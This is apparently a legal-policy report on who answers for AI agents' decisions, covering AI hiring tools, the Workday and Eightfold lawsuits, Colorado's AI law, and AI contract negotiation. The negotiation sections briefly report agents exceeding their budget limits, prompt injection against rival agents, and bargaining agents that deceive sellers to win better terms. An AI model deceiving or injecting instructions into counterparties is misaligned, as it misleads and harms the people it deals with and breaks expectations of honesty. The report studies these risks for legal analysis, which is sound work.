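Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado over the 2024 Act on 9 April 2026. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026), xAI argued that the Act violated constitutional protections of free speech, due process and equal treatment, and limits on how far states can regulate interstate commerce. The US Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later. The department argued that the Act broke the guarantee of equal protection by making AI companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. This was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

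Colorado joined xAI and the department in asking for a pause in enforcing the Act, and a magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the order protected companies from penalties until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI had 28 days to make that request or amend its complaint once Colorado adopted implementing rules or a replacement law, according to HR Dive (2026). The governor signed the replacement less than three weeks after the order. The court does not appear to have ruled on the constitutional questions by early December.

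The replacement law removed most of what the Justice Department had attacked. Since it does not require companies to prevent disparate impact, it is hard to argue that it forces them to treat people differently by race or sex. The free-speech argument could survive in some form, because the law compels companies to make statements to applicants. But American courts have long been more tolerant of laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts about their own services, and a notice that software ranked an application seems close to that kind of disclosure.

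The lawsuit was part of a wider federal campaign. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump issued in December 2025, set up a process for discouraging and challenging state AI laws (Proskauer, *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law; that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. In July 2026 the administration published a further proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, even though the state had already repealed it (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). States have continued to pass AI laws (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

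Federal pressure may still have influenced which duties survived in Colorado. The state kept the duties to notify and explain but dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, which the Justice Department had attacked. It is hard to know how much the lawsuit contributed, because businesses and some state politicians had wanted to narrow the 2024 Act long before xAI sued.

### Who gets nothing from these laws

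If the lamp maker is a company, none of the four sets of rules protects it, because they cover only individuals. Halden's agent can drop it as a supplier without a notice, an explanation or a human review, even if that puts eleven people out of work. A sole trader is an individual, so she might be able to use the GDPR if the agent relied on her personal data and ended a contract she depended on. Colorado's law would not help her, because supplying lamps is not one of the domains it covers.

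The laws differ on whether they cover freelancers. Colorado's Act covers work only if it creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. If Halden's agent stopped giving work to a freelance photographer in Denver because it rated her unreliable, she would have no rights under the Act, although an applicant for a staff photographer job would. California's rules include opportunities for independent contractors. The GDPR covers both employees and freelancers, as long as the effect on the person is significant.

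People whom a system never considers are even harder to protect. Suppose Halden's software shows an advert for warehouse jobs almost entirely to men under 35. A woman of 50 never sees it, never applies and receives no rejection, so Halden has no decision to explain to her. Colorado excludes advertising and marketing from its definition of a consequential decision, and California also excludes advertising. The EU AI Act will protect people like her better once its high-risk duties start, because they cover the targeting of job adverts.

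Lists of domains also leave out decisions that can matter greatly to the person affected. Halden might close a customer's account or refuse to refund a €2,000 sofa because an agent marked her as a probable fraudster. Colorado's law would not apply, because its domains do not include furniture and it exempts fraud prevention. The GDPR has no such list, so she could argue that the decision affected her significantly. This open-ended test can cover cases that legislators did not foresee, but it leaves her unsure whether she has a right until an authority or court decides.

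Small losses generally fail that test. European data protection authorities accept that personalised pricing can have a significant effect, but their example is a price so high that it effectively keeps someone from buying. An extra €25 for a table does not do that, so any protection would have to come from laws specifically on pricing. The tests apply to the effect on each person, not the combined effect. Halden could therefore owe an explanation to a single applicant who missed an interview, but none to 100,000 shoppers who together paid €2.5 million more.

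## Who answers when an AI system rejects a job applicant?

The employer almost always answers for the rejection. Laws against job discrimination in the United States, the EU and Britain apply to whoever refuses to hire someone, so Halden is as responsible for a hiring agent it configured as for a human recruiter or a licensed product.

The applicant still has to show that something unlawful happened, and that can depend on who made the tool. Two large American lawsuits target Workday and Eightfold, which sell hiring software. Both rely on the seller being a separate company from the employer, so neither would work the same way against an employer that builds its own software.

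### From upload to rejection

Workday sells personnel software that employers connect to their own websites. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarizes how Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday, says he applied for jobs through the software. He would click on an advert on a site such as LinkedIn, arrive at a Workday page on the employer's website, create an account and upload his CV. Some employers also required a personality test.

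One Workday feature, Candidate Skills Match, picks out the skills in a job advert and an application and compares them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the feature reports the match to the employer in grades from "strong" to "low". Workday's customers can switch the feature off or ignore it.

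Halden's agent does much the same and then applies a cut-off at thirtieth place. Suppose an applicant scores 71 out of 100 and the person in thirtieth place scores 72. The agent rejects the applicant, although nobody at Halden chose 72 as the pass mark. The pass mark depends on who else applied, so the same application might have succeeded a month earlier.

Unless a law such as Colorado's requires a notice, the company can send her a polite rejection email that doesn't mention her score or the agent. Sometimes the only clue that an agent was involved is the timing of the email. Mobley says he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

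### Why a sale makes no difference

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 employees from refusing to hire someone because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other federal laws cover disability and, for people aged 40 and over, age. In Mobley's case, the court found nothing in these laws that treats an automated decision differently from a human one, and noted that employers cannot avoid liability by delegating hiring to someone else.

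An applicant can claim that the employer meant to discriminate, or that a neutral-looking practice had a disparate impact, which means it disadvantaged a protected group without sufficient justification. Intent is hard to show when software does the screening, so disputes over hiring software are mostly about disparate impact. The court dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not enough to prove intent.

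### A disparate-impact calculation

Suppose Halden fills 17 similar jobs in its American shops in a year. A thousand men and a thousand women apply, and for each job the agent passes the top thirty to a recruiter, 510 people in all. Of these, 300 are men and 210 are women. The pass rate is 30% for men and 21% for women, so the women's rate is 0.70 times the men's.

Under guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Halden would have reached 0.80 by passing 227 women and 283 men for the same 510 places.

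The ratio is a rule of thumb and can mislead in small samples. If only 100 men and 100 women had applied and passed at these rates, an agent that treated both groups alike would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. With a thousand of each, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The ratio also depends on the cut-off. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, the women's average is slightly lower, and the ratio is 0.70 when 30% of men pass. The ratio would rise to about 0.81 if Halden relaxed the cut-off so that 60% of men passed, and fall to about 0.54 if only 5% did. Halden could therefore move from one side of the guideline to the other without changing how the agent scores anyone.

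A low ratio alone does not make Halden liable. Once applicants have tied the disparity to a particular practice, Halden can defend the practice under Title VII by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the agent marks down gaps in employment, which are more common among women who have cared for children, Halden would need evidence that such gaps predict poor work in its shops. Even then, the applicants could win by showing that Halden refused to adopt an equally useful but less discriminatory method. Because Halden configured the agent itself, it could hardly argue that only a vendor could have made the change.

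Employers have an easier defense in age cases, where they can rely on a reasonable factor other than age. In the EU and Britain, the equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Neither has a four-fifths guideline, and the employer has to show that it used a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

### How biased are the tools?

The best-known biased hiring tool was built in-house. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained an experimental system on ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and that the system marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the project and said its recruiters had never used it to evaluate candidates. The public found out because people who had worked on the system talked to a journalist.

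Newer tools built on language models show smaller and less predictable biases. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned names that suggested race and sex. The models scored women higher than similar men, but Black men lower than other applicants with similar qualifications. These differences could change a person's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

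Human recruiters are not obviously better. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent roughly 83,000 fictitious applications to large American employers. Applicants with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to hear back.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that telling a model not to discriminate worked in simple tests but often failed in realistic ones. When they added details such as a company's name and culture, or an instruction to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The direction of the bias would be no defence for an employer, because Title VII protects everyone from discrimination by race or sex.

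The two researchers shrank the gap, usually to below 1%, by altering how the models represented race and sex internally. Halden could not do this with its hiring agent because it only pays for access to someone else's model. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both experiments, so the exact figures may no longer apply. But if a few sentences about the employer can change the result, Halden has to test its own configured agent, because a model maker's general test for bias cannot show whether that agent is fair.

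A human reviewer may not correct a biased recommendation. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among job candidates with help from a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races at similar rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. Halden's recruiter, who reads the top thirty with their scores, might do the same.

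Some unfairness falls outside discrimination law. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) describes a simulation of hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who had used the same language model as the employer to write their CVs were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own. The choice of chatbot is not a protected characteristic, so a rejected applicant would have a discrimination claim only if the preference also disadvantaged a protected group.

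The most favourable evidence for using AI in hiring comes from interviews. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still in the job after a month. Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI. The experiment is good evidence for AI interviews, but it did not test an agent that rejects people by itself, because human recruiters made every hiring decision.

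### Mobley's case against the vendor

Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, and has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday argued that the laws on employers did not apply to it because it was a software vendor.

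In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the main claims go ahead. The federal laws define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated the rejection of candidates to its software. Lin rejected the argument that Workday was also an employment agency, because the company did not find candidates for employers.

Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers don't know it does this. The employers lack intent, so if the law does not cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. The agent theory allows the vendor to be held liable, but it does not cover all software. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet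 took no part in the decision.

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. She reasoned that they all share the question of whether the system disadvantages older people, even if employers gave its recommendations different weight. At that stage Mobley had to make substantial allegations but did not have to prove them.

The rulings since then have mostly gone against Workday:

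- In March 2026 Lin held that applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, as Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, explains. In July she refused Workday permission for an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.
- In June she let claims under California law proceed for applicants elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, note that this makes Workday answerable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.
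- Workday won an important point the same month, when the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protected its bias-testing data. Law360 reports that the company does not have to hand the data over.

In September, the applicants asked the court to turn the case into a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday also says that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

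Similar stories of rejection do little to show whether the features made things worse, because most applications fail with or without AI. Citing a Workday witness, the applicants put the total for 2024 at more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every thirteen applications. The court has not yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

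### What changes if the employer builds the tool

Halden is directly liable as the employer, so the agent theory adds nothing to a claim against it. An agent in this legal sense is a separate person or company, and nobody can sue software.

The gap in Lin's hypothetical also disappears, because if Halden's own data team deliberately screened out graduates of certain colleges, a court would probably treat the team's knowledge as Halden's. Mobley's fellow plaintiffs similarly argued in 2026 that Workday was liable as an ordinary employer because it used the same procedures to select its own staff. Maatman and colleagues report that Lin struck out this argument because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it, so she did not rule on its merits.

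The applicant loses more on evidence. Mobley could point to over 100 failed applications in several industries with Workday as the common factor, which the court found more compelling than a similar run of failures at a single employer. Someone rejected by Halden's agent has only one failed application, and the court noted, when it distinguished an earlier case, that a single data point cannot support an inference of disparity. She would need figures for Halden's other applicants, which only Halden has.

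For a configured agent, the applicant might also try to sue the model maker. The model maker could compare itself to the spreadsheet company, since it supplied a general tool and Halden told it to rank people. She could answer that a spreadsheet only applies the user's rule, whereas the model evaluates each application. But Lin's test depends on which function the employer delegated to the other company. Halden may not have delegated any part of hiring to a company that does not know its model is being used for hiring, though the ruling does not settle this.

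### The lawsuit against Eightfold

Eightfold sells software that predicts how well applicants will do in a job. Two applicants sued the company in January 2026. In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Kistler and Bhaumik (2026) allege that Eightfold secretly collects information about applicants, much of it sensitive and often inaccurate, and scores them from 0 to 5. They do not allege discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) lists Microsoft and Chevron among the customers and reports that some of the information allegedly comes from social media profiles. Eightfold has denied scraping social media.

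The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates companies that compile reports about people for lenders, landlords and employers. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* explains that the law covers information about a person's character and reputation as well as credit. Before getting such a report, an employer must tell the applicant in a separate document. Before rejecting her because of it, the employer must give her a copy and a summary of her rights, and she can dispute mistakes. If Eightfold's scores count as such reports, applicants are entitled to these protections even if the scores treat every group equally.

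A claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) would suit an applicant who cannot prove bias. She would not have to compare herself with anyone, and a company that wilfully breaks the Act can owe each person $100 to $1,000 without proof of loss. The FCRA class action had reached federal court by April, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). In October, Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) still treated the main question as undecided.

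The theory depends on a vendor even more than Mobley's does. A "consumer report" has to come from a consumer reporting agency, a company that assembles information about people to supply to others, and Halden's agent supplies its scores only to Halden. The Act also exempts information solely about a company's own "transactions or experiences" with a person, as *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* points out. If Halden collected the same online profiles as a vendor and calculated the same score, the applicant would probably have no right under the Act to see it. She would have rights only over reports Halden bought from outside, such as a background check.

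California has partly filled this gap. An employer there that does its own search of certain public records on an applicant, such as convictions and lawsuits, generally has to give the applicant a copy. This duty does not cover social media posts or a score based on them, but it shows that legislators can write disclosure rules for work done in-house.

### The federal retreat and the states

The US government has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give them the lowest priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which investigates complaints against employers, then told its staff to close its remaining disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. Mills reports that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in a June 2026 memorandum that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines conflict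 with Title VII.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and that law still stands. Applicants can still sue, as Mobley has done, but they lose an agency that can demand an employer's hiring data before anyone files a lawsuit. That loss is greater with an in-house agent, because no outside company has a copy of the data.

Some states are moving in the opposite direction. In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states jointly declared that disparate-impact liability remained lawful and enforceable. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell applicants when they use it. Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, in force since October, prevents employers from citing their use of AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

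California's rules, in force since October 2025, may be the most useful to someone rejected by an in-house agent. They require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, so the figures needed for a disparate-impact claim should still exist when a court asks for them. A court can also consider whether the employer tested its system for bias, which gives Halden a reason to run such tests even though no law directly requires it to.

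### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 would make an employer publish the ratio in the example above. Since July 2023, employers that use an automated tool to screen people for hiring or promotion have needed an independent bias audit every year. They must post a summary of the results and give candidates ten business days' notice. The law applies to whoever uses the tool, so it covers in-house agents as well as licensed ones. It sets no minimum ratio, so Halden could publish 0.70 and keep using the agent. The audit also would not have to cover age or disability.

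The law also covers only tools that serve to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, a tool's output must be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or override conclusions that humans reached in other ways. Halden's agent seems to qualify, because its ranking is the only reason applicants below thirtieth place fail. But Halden makes that judgement first. If Halden decides the ranking is just one consideration for its recruiter, it commissions no audit and posts nothing, and an applicant has no document to challenge.

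For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers did not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no audit on its website is violating the law, does not use such a tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the definition.

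New York City did little to check whether companies complied with Local Law 144, its law on automated hiring tools. The New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), called the city's handling of complaints ineffective. When auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

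Since January 2026 the department has investigated employers on its own initiative and issued its first substantial fines, according to Mills. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day. Investigators looking for licensed tools can start with the vendors, which often advertise their customers' names. They can find an in-house agent only by questioning employers one by one or waiting for an insider to report it.

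## Who answers when an AI agent bargains or makes promises?

What an AI agent says or agrees to in a negotiation generally counts as the act of the company that uses it, whether the company built, configured or licensed the agent. This helps a supplier who wants Halden to keep a promise its bargaining agent made, but the same rules also bind a supplier to a deal she regrets. To get out of the deal, she has to show that the agent misled her or that the law forbids the terms, and small businesses have fewer such laws to rely on than consumers do.

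### From instructions to a deal

Suppose Halden's buyers tell the bargaining agent to ask the lamp maker for 90 days to pay, accept nothing below 60, and offer up to 2% more per lamp in return. The agent sends the lamp maker's owner a link to a chat, where she writes that she can wait 45 days. The agent compares her answer with its limits and offers 1% more per lamp for 75 days. If she agrees, it restates the terms, asks her to confirm them and writes them into the renewal. If she insists on 45, it passes the case to a human buyer.

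Companies can use AI agents to negotiate with many suppliers at once. Pactum, which sells negotiation agents, calls this a campaign. According to Pactum's *Capture savings*, the customer sets "the ask and the limits once" and the agents then negotiate with every supplier the campaign covers.

Under contract law, most of the agent's messages don't bind anyone. Asking the owner how long she can wait for payment is only an invitation to negotiate. But "We will pay 1% more if you accept 75 days" is an offer, and if she accepts it, she enters a contract without ever seeing the agent's limits.

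Halden can write the limits into the model's instructions or have ordinary software check every offer before it goes out. The second method is safer. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had language models haggle over cars, electronics and property. Some buyer agents spent more than the budget in their instructions, and some sellers accepted less than the goods had cost them. The DRCF recommends clear thresholds at which an agent must get human approval, which would also catch some of these mistakes.

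### How suppliers came to bargain with software

Walmart was an early user of AI agents that negotiate, with software from Pactum. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* reports that Walmart had more than 100,000 suppliers and that about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. Hiring people to bargain with these small suppliers would have cost more than it gained, but the software made bargaining worthwhile. ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* reports that the software reached deals with 68% of the suppliers that took part and saved Walmart 3% on average. It could run 2,000 negotiations at once.

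By 2025, companies differed in how much they left to the agent. Walmart let AI settle restocking terms for some cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval, while at Maersk a human expert approved the final agreement (MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics, *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*). In July 2026, Procurement Magazine described Walmart as using Pactum at scale for payment terms and discounts. Pactum says that more than 50 large companies now put $55 billion of spending through its software. One of them, Honeywell, has run over 2,500 negotiations and "improved payment terms by 10%", which for a buyer normally means paying later.

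Most of the published figures come from the buyers' side. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports the main exception, that about 75% of Walmart's suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human. They may well have liked being able to answer in their own time, but a supplier can prefer the chatbot and still get a poor deal.

### A promise that the company disowned

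The best-known case about an AI system's promises is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt looked for a flight to Toronto. A chatbot on Air Canada's website said that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but its answer linked to a page that said the airline would not reduce a fare after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but Air Canada refused.

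Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but argued that it was not liable for them. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, so the company was responsible for it as it would be for a static page. It also found that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another.

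Moffatt won 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had not explained what kind of system the chatbot was, and the tribunal did not ask who had made it.

The decision does not bind other courts, and it is less useful to the lamp maker than to a customer of Halden's. Moffatt won because Air Canada had been careless about what it told a consumer, not because the chatbot's statement was a contractual promise. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because their relationship was that of a service provider and a consumer. Businesses negotiating a contract normally have to look after their own interests, so a court may be less willing to find such a duty between them.

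The amount of damages can differ too. Damages for a misleading statement put people where they would have been if nobody had made it, while damages for breach of contract put them where they would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Suppose the agent tells the lamp maker that Halden will order 5,000 lamps next year if she accepts 75 days. If that figure is in the contract and Halden orders only 1,000, she can claim the profit on the other 4,000. If it appears only in the chat, she may have to settle for her losses from agreeing to wait. She should therefore insist that the renewal include every promise that matters to her, and keep a copy of the chat, as Moffatt did.

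### Contracts that no human read

American law recognised automated contracts long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a human reviewing what it does. Two such programs can make a contract even if no person knew about it or read the terms, and a program can also make one with a human. New York has its own law on electronic transactions, and a federal statute also recognises contracts made through electronic agents. The word "agent" is misleading because the program is legally a tool, not a representative like an employee.

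UETA also protects people who make a mistake when dealing with a machine. Suppose the owner of an Ohio lamp maker means to offer Halden 100 lamps but types 1,000, and the agent accepts at once. She can undo the deal if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, and if she reports it promptly, follows reasonable instructions about returning anything she received, and has not benefited from it. Halden cannot exclude this right by contract. But the Act gives the right to an "individual", so it is less clear that she could use it when acting for a company. Ordinary contract law, not this rule, governs mistakes by Halden's agent.

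In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered how that law applies when programs make a very strange deal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that supplied most of the exchange's orders, which left few orders on the market. Quoine's system then wrongly flagged two traders as possibly unable to repay their loans, and automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price available.

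The best price came from B2C2, a trading company. One of its directors had programmed its software to default to a price of 10 bitcoin per ether whenever it had too little market data, while the market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold around 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. It would have received about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it.

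The court held that the trades were valid contracts and that Quoine had broken its own agreement with B2C2 by cancelling them. Under Singapore law, a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about its terms and the other side knew. Because the programs could not know of a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer, a director of B2C2, knew from the time of writing the software until the contracts were made. The result might have been different if the director had set the price to profit from other people's mistakes, or had learned of the fault and left the software running. But the court accepted that the director had mainly wanted to keep the software working and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority also thought that the traders had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms.

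Jonathan Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge, dissented. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and argued that the court should have asked what a person would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, anyone would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, as B2C2 did the next morning when it emailed Quoine about a "major" database breakdown.

The majority limited its approach to deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. Halden's bargaining agent is built on a language model and may answer the same message in different ways. Nobody at Halden chose the words of a particular offer, so it is hard to say whose knowledge should count. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* takes up this question. Mance's test would be easier to apply to such an agent because it does not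 depend on what a programmer was thinking months earlier. But under it, companies could never be quite sure that an unusually good deal would stand.

### When the deal surprises the company

The UN's trade law commission adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no force in a country until that country enacts it, but it gives the clearest answers so far, and it covers systems that behave unpredictably.

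Article 7 attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The accompanying guide suggests considering who deploys the system, who controls its settings and who benefits from the action. For the bargaining agent, each factor points to Halden rather than the model maker, even if the result is surprising. Under Article 10, a company cannot excuse a breach of the law merely by saying that it used an automated system.

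Article 8, which countries can leave out, makes an exception for unexpected actions. The other party cannot rely on an action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

If Halden's agent agrees to pay after 45 days although it was told not to accept less than 60, the lamp maker can hold Halden to 45 because she had no way of knowing about the limit. If the agent offers €400 for a lamp that has always cost €40, she should realise that something is wrong, and Halden can probably refuse to pay.

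The first condition is harder for Halden when the agent has a known weakness, such as Claude's readiness to give discounts in the vending-machine trial that Gardhouse and colleagues describe. A company that has read about this can hardly claim it could not have expected its agent to do the same. Leaving an agent untested would not help, since the rule depends on what the company could reasonably have expected. Tests also need to resemble the real market. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), an agent trained only in one-to-one negotiations reached far fewer deals once it had to compete with rivals for scarce customers.

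UNCITRAL considered requiring companies to tell the other side about their systems, for example that a person is dealing with a machine, but left this to other laws. It also left open how to judge what a company "knew" when only its software took part. A supplier in a country that enacts the Model Law would know whom to hold responsible, but would have to rely on other laws for any right to information or fair terms.

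### Does the side with the weaker agent lose?

The lamp maker could use her own agent, but several experiments suggest that she would be at a disadvantage if Halden's were better.

Zhu and colleagues had nine models bargain with one another as buyers and sellers over 50 products, with five budgets for each product and up to 30 rounds. When selling, most of the models earned roughly ten times as much profit as GPT-3.5, the weakest. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Replacing the worst buyer with the best changed the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while replacing the seller changed it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. This is bad for small suppliers, who are always the sellers. All nine models are now old, so the gaps between current ones may be different.

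In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each let a Claude agent trade real belongings for them in an office market in December 2025, with $100 to spend and no chance to intervene. The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, it randomly gave people either its best model at the time, Opus 4.5, or its smallest, Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same broken bicycle sold for $38 when Haiku was the seller's agent and $65 when Opus was.

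The people with the weaker model did not notice that they had done worse. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, and those with Opus rated theirs 4.05. The participants were volunteers from a single company and the sums were small, but the result is a reason not to read too much into surveys that find suppliers satisfied. Suppliers who do not know they did badly will also not look for a legal remedy.

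A more capable model does not always negotiate a better deal for the company using it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that in simulated supply chains, when there was more money to divide, buyers using the more capable GPT-5.2 left more of the gains to the seller than buyers using smaller models did. The difference may come from the set-up or from how developers trained the newer models. If the result holds for Halden, upgrading its agent could benefit the lamp maker. Either way, the lamp maker could not tell from the name of Halden's model how hard a bargain to expect.

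In a competition with over 180,000 negotiations between agents following instructions written by people, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that warm agents did better on every main measure, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants used prompt injection, slipping instructions for the other side's agent into a message. If a supplier did this to Halden, she would have trouble enforcing the deal, because she would know that Halden had not meant to agree to it.

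*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) found that when buyer agents were allowed to deceive sellers, their deal rate rose by about 11 percentage points and they generally scored better. A company that rewards its agent only for getting good terms may therefore end up with an agent that lies, even if it never told the agent to.

These experiments mostly test haggling over price. They provide less evidence about dependence, which is probably the lamp maker's bigger problem. If Halden buys half of her lamps, she may accept 75 days however good her agent is.

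### Knowing that it is a machine

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required that people be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty applies to systems in every risk category, and the postponement of the high-risk rules did not delay it.

The provider must design the system to inform people clearly, no later than their first interaction with it. Halden probably counts as the provider of the agent it configured, so it would owe this duty. The vendor would owe it if Halden had licensed a finished product. The maximum fine is the same as for a deployer that breaches Article 26.

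Article 50 protects people whether or not they are consumers. The owner of the lamp maker is a person reading the agent's messages, so the agent has to identify itself to her even though the contract is with her company. If her own agent handles the exchange, there may be no person to inform.

Knowing this can help her. She might ask for a human buyer, save the chat, or stop worrying about offending anyone with a low counter-offer. But the agent does not have to reveal its limits, its instructions or what it offered other suppliers. The Act also does not let her cancel the contract just because the agent never identified itself. To do that, she would need to show under national contract law that this misled her in a way that mattered.

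### What a small supplier can still use

If the lamp maker is a company, consumer law and the laws on personal data and automated decisions generally do not protect it. Legislators usually assume that businesses can look after themselves, which is often true of a car manufacturer but less often of a firm with eleven employees.

The most useful law for her may be the EU's 2011 directive on late payment. It lets companies agree to payment terms longer than 60 days only if they do so expressly and the term is not grossly unfair to the supplier. Courts consider, among other things, good commercial practice and whether the buyer had an objective reason for the delay. A grossly unfair term is unenforceable or entitles the supplier to compensation. Britain kept a similar rule. Agreeing to 75 days in a chat is probably express enough, so the dispute would be about unfairness, and the extra 1% per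 lamp would count in Halden's favour.

Suppliers rarely sue a customer they depend on. The directive therefore requires countries to let business associations challenge grossly unfair terms in court. In Britain, a firm with fewer than 50 staff can complain about a larger customer's payment practices to the Small Business Commissioner, who can investigate and make recommendations but cannot order payment.

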